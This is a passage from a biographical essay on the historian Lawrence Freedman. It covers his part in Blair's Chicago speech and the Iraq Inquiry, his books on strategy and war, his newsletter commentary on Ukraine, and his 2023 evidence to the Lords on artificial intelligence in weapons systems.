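Books by John Kampfner in 2003 and Anthony Seldon in 2005 had named Freedman as the drafter of the Chicago speech, so his role was already public when Brown appointed him to the inquiry. The journalist Michael Crick raised it almost at once, writing that critics of the war might call Freedman "himself one of the causes of the war". Others suspected that Brown had put him on the panel to protect Blair.

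At the hearings, witnesses disagreed about whether Blair's policy had hardened after he met Bush at Crawford, Texas, in April 2002. Powell and Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, denied that it had and pointed to the Chicago speech, according to *Member of Inquiry 'wrote Blair speech on military intervention'*, a Times report of 18 January 2010. This made the connection more awkward, because Blair's side was using a text Freedman had helped to write as evidence on a question the panel had to decide.

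Freedman wrote to Chilcot that morning, before Powell gave evidence. By then the committee had been taking public evidence for almost two months. Freedman described his part in the speech, stressed that he had been writing about Kosovo, and enclosed the memo. The Inquiry published both the letter and the memo.

In September 2002 Freedman also proposed to Powell that Blair should meet some outside experts, and on 19 November he and five other specialists discussed Iraq with Blair and the foreign secretary, Jack Straw. The Iraq Inquiry's *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, mid-2001 to January 2003* reproduces part of the agenda, which included whether only an authoritarian regime could govern Iraq and whether its communities could work together. An official advised Blair to begin by saying that talking about Iraq after Saddam did not mean the government wanted to remove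 him. Freedman has said that he suggested the seminar because he was worried about the aftermath of a war. He therefore played a minor part in the planning that the committee later condemned, though he had tried to draw attention to the problem.

In his 2017 article he added that people had regularly, and wrongly, called him Blair's foreign policy adviser. He had contributed to a few later speeches, but only the Chicago speech retained much of his material.

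Eleven days after the letter, Freedman helped question Blair. New Statesman (2010) reported that he challenged Blair about the words "beyond doubt", which Blair had used to describe his belief in the intelligence. The point was well chosen, since the committee eventually found that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. But the hearing as a whole disappointed many people. Macintyre (2010), in *Chilcot at lunchtime*, called it a wasted opportunity and a chat in which both sides could quote selectively from the documents.

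The disclosure showed what Freedman had written and when, so anyone could now compare it with the speech, but it left open whether he should have been on the panel. The report's criticism of Blair is strong evidence against the suspicion that Freedman was there to protect him. It is weaker evidence that Freedman could be impartial about the speech, because he wrote the tests and it would suit him to find that they were sound and Blair had neglected them, but not that the speech had encouraged the war. The report was also unanimous, and Freedman has said that the members' disagreements rarely touched its broad thrust, so outsiders cannot tell how far he shaped it.

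### Iraq against the five tests

Freedman applied the tests to Iraq in both of his 2017 pieces. He returned to the subject in March 2023, the war's twentieth anniversary, with three essays for his newsletter. He considered why ministers had accepted intelligence they should have questioned, and how military leaders had pressed for a prominent part in the invasion but tried to avoid a prominent part in the occupation. In the third essay, *Blair's decision to support Bush's War* (2023), he traced Blair's decision back to Kosovo. Blair had urged NATO to persist and to prepare ground troops, and Milosevic's capitulation in June 1999 made Blair more confident in his own judgement. Blair had also seen the resistance Clinton faced at home, and worried that the Americans might stay out of the next European crisis. Freedman drew on the Inquiry's work for these essays but labelled them his personal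 reflections.

Blair passed the first test in the sense that he was sure of his case. As late as 17 March 2003, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares the government's agreed assessments, told him that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry blamed both the assessments and the failure to challenge them. Freedman had meant the test to make governments check their evidence, but as worded it required only that they feel certain. He has since said that he would probably add something about persuading the public, because of the dangers of taking a divided country to war.

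On the second test, the committee found that diplomacy had not been exhausted. The weapons inspectors were reporting better co-operation from Iraq, and most members of the Security Council wanted them to continue. Freedman says the only reason to start in March was the American military timetable. Soon after the report appeared, Seth Center, a historian at the US State Department, argued in *Policy Roundtable 1-1 (2016) on the Chilcot Inquiry* (Center, Ellison and colleagues, 2016) that "exhaustion" was an elusive standard. He thought more time would have helped only if it had produced a second resolution, proof that Iraq had disarmed, or proof that other states were simply obstructing a resolution, and that ministers could reasonably have expected none of these. His argument would be stronger if waiting had been dangerous, but the committee found that Saddam posed no imminent threat and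 that containment could have continued for some time. Britain therefore stood to lose little by waiting, even with no guarantee of a clear answer.

The result of the third test is mixed. Freedman judges that the government had a feasible military option, and Baghdad fell in less than a month. The committee agreed that the invasion succeeded militarily. But it found that the army had too little time to prepare three brigades, and that from 2006 Britain was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan without the resources for both. By 2007 British commanders in Basra were releasing detainees in return for a militia's promise to stop attacking their troops, a deal the committee called humiliating.

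Blair recognised the fourth test in July 2002, when he mentioned the need for a long-term commitment to Iraq in the same note that promised Bush his support "whatever". But the committee found that he never ensured there was a realistic, properly funded plan. He told the Inquiry that nobody could have foreseen the difficulties that followed. The committee disagreed, because officials had identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion. Afterwards, the government's most consistent aim was to reduce the number of British troops, which is close to the preoccupation with leaving that Freedman had attacked in 1999.

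The fifth test depends most on opinion. Freedman himself suspects that for Blair the national interest meant keeping the special relationship with the United States, and that this overrode everything else. The committee concluded that Blair had overestimated his influence over American decisions, and that the relationship could survive honest disagreement. Rangwala takes the report's central judgement to be its remark that influence is a means to an end and should not be an objective in itself. He notes that the United States had no military need for British ground troops, and that the British government chose the size of its force largely to impress the Americans, without asking what it wanted the resulting influence for.

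Blair wrote in his memoirs that the tests showed "what a finely balanced case it was". According to the committee's findings, he failed two of them and passed the first only because he trusted faulty intelligence. But nobody has established whether a war must pass all five or whether a government may weigh one against another. Freedman raises this problem and recommends treating the tests as questions a government should have to answer. As he claims, they would have encouraged caution in 2002 and 2003, but they could not have stopped a prime minister who thought the American alliance mattered more than the other four tests.

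### The benefit of hindsight

Early in 2017 Freedman gave a lecture at King's on being a historian in a public inquiry, which the Strand Group published as *Historical Research and Political Accountability*. Speaking only for himself, he said that lawyers answer the question they are asked, while historians always look for more interesting ones. Historians listen to hearsay and even gossip, and often care less about who was responsible than what an event reveals about wider forces. They answer mainly to their peers and publishers. An inquiry, by contrast, has to pass judgement on living people, as the public expects.

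When Freedman wrote the official history of the Falklands Campaign, he had not seen it as his job to assign blame. He had condensed several files into a page, and readers had to trust him about the rest. The Iraq committee could not count on that trust, because so many people expected a whitewash. Freedman thinks its members at first hoped to write a fairly short report, but they came to see that they would have to lay out the evidence for every judgement. The report became a chronicle with occasional commentary, closer to Gilbert's way of writing history than to Freedman's.

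Freedman also defended the decision not to use lawyers. He argued that if the panel had used even one, witnesses would have brought their own, who would have told them to say as little as possible. He thought the questioning had worked better with officials and officers than with politicians. He would have preferred to hold the hearings later, but the public wanted to see the people responsible face questions.

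Hindsight gives a historian an unfair advantage over ministers who were exhausted, short of information and dealing with several crises at once. It also makes the clues that turned out to matter look more obvious than they were. Freedman said the only fair test is whether a decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and that the Inquiry had tried to apply it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable, thought hindsight had shaped the report anyway, and that its criticism of the government's exaggerated claims would have looked very different if inspectors had found the weapons. He is probably right about how readers would have reacted, but the claims went further than the intelligence at the time, whatever the inspectors found later, and the warnings about the occupation were already in the files.

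Freedman had learned from the Falklands that publishing the facts may achieve very little. In the official history, he reported that the government credited the Rapier missile with shooting down 14 Argentine aircraft, and probably six more. The true figure was probably one. The Ministry of Defence used the inflated numbers to sell the missile abroad and quietly persuaded the chairman of a parliamentary committee to drop the matter. Freedman could not recall any journalist reporting this.

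## Later books, Comment is Freed and views on artificial intelligence

Freedman's later books are mostly for general readers. *Kennedy's Wars* (2000) covers President Kennedy's handling of the crises over Berlin, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam. *A Choice of Enemies* (2008) covers American policy in the Middle East since the Carter presidency and won the 2009 Lionel Gelber Prize, a Canadian award for books on world affairs. *Ukraine and the Art of Strategy* (2019) examines the conflict that began when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

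### Strategy, prediction and command

Freedman's *Strategy: A History* (2013) is more than 700 pages long and starts with chimpanzees, which form coalitions against stronger rivals. His earlier book on nuclear strategy used Liddell Hart's military definition of strategy. In the 2013 book he calls strategy "the art of creating power", meaning getting more out of a situation than the initial balance of strength would suggest. This definition lets him write about revolutionaries, election campaigns and business executives as well as generals.

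Freedman distinguishes a strategy from a plan. A planner can assume that one step will lead to the next, but people need a strategy when others with different interests may get in the way. A strategist therefore mostly tries to get from the present difficulty to a somewhat better position, and then has to think again. Freedman uses the story of David and Goliath to show how much a clever move depends on what follows it. The sling let David surprise Goliath, but David still had to kill him before he could recover, and the victory counted only because the Philistines accepted the result and fled.

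Freedman's definition is so wide, covering almost any attempt to get one's way against resistance, that it is difficult to say much that is true of all strategy. He seems comfortable with that. In the second part of his 2023 interview with Schneider, ChinaTalk's *Lawrence Freedman Part 2*, he said he had learned from his own glimpses of government that strategy is less deliberate than it looks. People's assumptions shift without their noticing, a decision may depend on a single conversation, and the people making it are often exhausted. Historians who list the five factors behind a decision can make it seem more methodical than it was.

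*The Future of War: A History* (2017) is about how people have imagined future wars. Freedman argues that they have repeatedly expected a decisive first blow and thought too little about what happens if the enemy fights on. One of his examples is *The Battle of Dorking*, a story that George Chesney, a British army engineer, published in 1871, soon after Prussia and its German allies had beaten France. In it the Germans destroy the British fleet with secret weapons, land on the south coast and rout ill-prepared volunteers in Surrey. Chesney wanted the government to reform the army, and Freedman finds that many such forecasts were really arguments about what a country should do immediately. He told Schneider that he had most enjoyed reading H. G. Wells, whom he credits with coining the name "atomic bomb". He also admires Hans Delbrück, the German historian who warned before 1914 that the next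 war might be one of attrition.

Some first blows succeed, as in June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a morning and won the war in six days. A history of failed predictions will also contain more failures than successes. Freedman's claim is easier to defend if it concerns the political result, since Israel's victory did not bring a settlement with its neighbours. The two wars he had studied most closely fit the claim well. Argentina took the Falklands in a day and lost them within three months, and the fall of Baghdad in April 2003 came near the beginning of the fighting in Iraq.

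Freedman wrote *Command* (2022) partly because historians focus so much on the two world wars, although there has been a great deal of fighting since. *Command* argues that military command is always political. Generals need to understand what a government wants from a war, and politicians need to know what their forces can do, so neither can leave the other to work alone. For example, in the autumn of 1950, after a successful landing at Inchon in Korea, General Douglas MacArthur drove north towards the Chinese border and discounted warnings that China would intervene. When China did intervene, he campaigned publicly for a wider war than President Truman wanted, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

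Freedman thinks dictators have a particular problem because their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news. He told Schneider that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade Ukraine after years of excluding people who disagreed with him. This is plausible, but Freedman had learned from the Iraq Inquiry that an elected government can disregard frank advice too.

### Jeremy Black's criticism

*On Strategists and Strategy* (2025) collects essays from 2014 to 2024, including pieces on Michael Howard, the strategist Colin Gray, the Chicago speech and the Iraq Inquiry. Jeremy Black, an emeritus professor of history at Exeter, reviewed it harshly that November. He called Freedman "fundamentally ahistorical", arguing that Freedman does not properly address how the past differed from the present and so treats history as "a data set for the present". He also complained that Freedman deals with China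 only through Sun Tzu and Mao, neither typical of Chinese strategy, and that he can neglect India and geography.

In the review, Black, who belongs to the same small profession, suggests that Howard's patronage gave Freedman key opportunities and that Brian Bond, a more experienced historian of war, was arguably a better choice for the King's chair in 1982. But he praises the essays on the Chicago speech and the Iraq Inquiry.

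Freedman would probably admit to using history for present purposes. He told ChinaTalk that people who do not understand the history will "get the future wrong". His example was the split between China and the Soviet Union, which from 1963 until the 1980s were as wary of each other as they were of the United States. He suspects that few current policymakers know this, and thinks they would be less certain that today's partnership between Moscow and Beijing will last if they did. Freedman is using history to inform policy here, but he does so to show that alliances depend on circumstances and can break down, whereas someone who treated the past as data would look for regularities.

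Black's complaint about China and India is harder to answer, at least for a book presented as a history of strategy. China is still something of a gap. When readers of his newsletter sent in questions in August 2026, Freedman left several about China for a separate post.

His working method helps to explain both the range of his books and their weaknesses. He starts writing before he has finished the research, because he only finds out what he needs to know once he is writing, and he often ends up with a different question from the one he began with. He loves archives, but thinks scholars pay far too little attention to what others have already written, and he was delighted to find a brilliant article that hardly anybody seemed to have read. A writer who relies on other people's research can write about many subjects, but he also inherits their mistakes, as Freedman did in the opening chapter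 of the Falklands history.

### Comment is Freed

Freedman writes the Substack newsletter Comment is Freed with his son Sam, a writer on British politics and policy. It was already running when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They divide the work by subject. Freedman and Freedman (2026) published ten posts in July 2026. Sam's five were all on British politics, while Lawrence wrote three about Russia's war in Ukraine, one about the fighting over the Strait of Hormuz and one about British and NATO defence. In the autumn of 2026, the sign-up page for Freedman's post *Ukraine* (2026) listed over 93,000 subscribers, without showing how many paid.

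Freedman's post of 8 September 2026, *Can Putin be persuaded he is not winning?*, is a good example of how he reasons about a war in progress. Freedman (2026) drew on the political scientist William Zartman's argument that enemies negotiate seriously only in a "hurting stalemate", when neither can win and both find the situation painful. Freedman thinks Ukraine has been trying to create one. It has survived and can imagine driving the Russians out completely, but knows it currently lacks the means. Its more limited aim is to make Putin see that the war is futile and accept talks on a ceasefire.

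Freedman argues that, by any ordinary calculation, Putin should already have seen it. He set out to subjugate the whole of Ukraine and has failed. His minimum aim now is to take the rest of the Luhansk and Donetsk regions, but even if he succeeded, he would gain ruined, depopulated land full of unexploded shells. Russia is suffering thousands of casualties a week and lasting damage to its economy.

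Putin had nevertheless shown no sign of giving way. Freedman (2026) had given some reasons a fortnight earlier in *Will Russia change course without a "cliff-edge" crisis?*, a reply to readers. Putin's generals give him optimistic accounts of their advances, he may believe that Russia can hurt Ukraine more than Ukraine can hurt Russia, and ordinary Russians have no way to register their opposition. The authorities can also put off a crisis with measures that make the underlying problem worse, such as having the central bank rescue a troubled lender, which adds to inflation. Freedman added that he is always nervous about doubting Russia's ability to adapt.

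The argument's weakness is its reliance on Zartman's idea that both sides must feel stuck. Outsiders can usually tell that a leader feels this way only once he starts to negotiate, so Freedman can explain why Putin ought to stop but not predict when he will. Ukraine's ability to keep up the pressure is also uncertain. In October Freedman wrote that Ukraine depended on the United States far less than it had in January 2025 but still needed intelligence that only the Americans could supply. He also mentioned reports that they had stopped warning Ukraine of incoming missiles and drones.

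Freedman is also writing a book about the war. He says he will not finish it until the fighting ends or pauses.

### Artificial intelligence in war

Freedman gave his fullest account of artificial intelligence on 11 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, as the only witness at a hearing of the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He told the peers several times that he was outside his field. A month later, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Freedman (2023) again said he had no specialist expertise in the technology, and that he wanted to start from the character of war as "a violent duel".

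One of Freedman's two worries about the way people discuss new weapons was the assumption that technology determines how armies fight. In practice, he said, armies add new technology to what they already use. In Ukraine, soldiers were fighting almost hand to hand in trenches, as they had in the First World War, while others nearby used tablets and satellite links to direct artillery. An infantry company may know far more about its surroundings than it once did, but that knowledge is of little use if the company has run out of shells.

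His other worry was the decisive first blow. In the invasion stories of the 1870s, the enemy began by cutting the telegraph line. In the digital age, people began to fear an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a cyberattack that would black out a whole country. Many expected one on 24 February 2022. According to Freedman, the Russians attempted a cyberattack, but it failed because people expected it and had prepared.

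A few minutes later he told the same committee something that complicates his example: at the start of the war, the Russians had very effectively knocked out Viasat, a satellite service the Ukrainians relied on. He called this jamming, but Viasat traced the failure to a cyberattack that disabled tens of thousands of modems. Ukraine recovered because Elon Musk's company supplied thousands of terminals for Starlink, its satellite network. The episode is better evidence that a country can survive a successful first attack than that the attack failed. It also shows how much recovery can depend on outsiders, since Musk limited the use of Starlink for strikes into Russia and at one point seemed ready to withdraw it.

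Freedman's general rule was that AI does well on narrow problems with plenty of data. The broader the problem or the less reliable the information, the more likely the machine is to mislead people. He would trust a driverless car on a motorway, for instance, but not in the middle of London. When the Bishop of Coventry raised warnings that machines with general intelligence might be close, Freedman agreed that developers were building a general capacity, but said his rule still applied. He noted that ChatGPT at the time tended to make things up when it could not find the obvious connections.

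Freedman's best example of a narrow problem was air defence. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, people collected reports from radar stations and observers, moved markers around on a table and decided which squadrons to send up. Israel's Iron Dome system does much the same with incoming rockets. Within seconds, it works out where they will land, which ones it can ignore and what is available to stop the rest. Freedman accepted that this leaves no time for a human decision. AI can also quickly assemble the material for choosing what to attack, including the legal considerations, and he thought it would have helped in the long arguments over targets during the Kosovo war. But he said people "absolutely" had to stay in the loop for those choices, because nobody should take so bold a step just because a computer recommended it.

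The line between defence and attack is sensible, but it does not guarantee against disaster. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Freedman told the peers that people come to trust systems that usually work well, and that the consequences of a mistake can then be larger. He was also troubled by systems whose answers nobody can explain. With older computers, a person who got a bad result could trace it to the bad data that caused it.

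Freedman was pessimistic about arms control. Governments had campaigned against landmines for years, yet both armies in Ukraine were laying them in great numbers. It was also difficult to say what a treaty should ban. Nobody would want to prohibit a robot that inspects a roadside bomb, and the technology that sends a drone to look at a trench may differ little from the technology that lets it drop a grenade there. Companies and volunteers, as well as states, were improvising weapons, so a government's signature counted for less than it once had. He expected that countries would have to work out their own restraints and hope that others were thinking similarly.

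He was not keen on a pause in AI development either, which a widely publicised open letter had demanded that March. A pause would leave everyone with the systems that already existed, and he thought it more realistic to teach people what those systems could and could not do. He saw some scope for control, since only companies and states with very large budgets could build the biggest models. He also wondered whether shortages of chips and electricity might cause progress to peak, though this has not happened.

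Freedman distrusts the phrase "arms race" when it suggests that everyone is running in the same direction. He thinks the race that matters is the daily one between a weapon and the efforts to neutralise it. By May 2023 electronic jamming had made some of the more sophisticated drones in Ukraine much less useful, and both armies were turning to cheap, expendable commercial models. In *Is Ukraine winning the drone race?*, Freedman (2026) recalled that Russia had seemed to be ahead barely six months earlier, thanks to a well-funded elite unit that tested new tactics and systematically attacked Ukrainian supply lines. By April 2026 he thought Ukraine had taken the lead.

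Freedman still prefers to see AI as an aid to human decisions. Early in 2026 he reviewed *AI, Automation, and War* by the sociologist Anthony King, who argues that armed forces use AI as a decision-making tool rather than a replacement for people. In Freedman's (2026) summary, King also stresses how far the armed forces have come to rely on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose commercial interests are global. Freedman found it refreshing to read a book "grounded in current military practices" (quoted in The Portobello Bookshop, *AI, Automation, and War*).

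When a peer asked in 2023 whether any drone in Ukraine had picked its own target, Freedman replied, "It just does not happen." His later reports on the war are less categorical. *Putin's Crimea Problem* (Freedman, 2026) describes the Hornet, a drone made by a company belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It worried the Russians because it appeared to be AI-enabled, and by June it was making an impact. Its makers wanted to combine the most advanced technology with mass production, although armies in 2023 had usually had to choose between the two. "AI-enabled" can mean anything from help with navigation to selecting targets, so the label alone does not establish that the Hornet makes the targeting decisions Freedman wanted to reserve for people.
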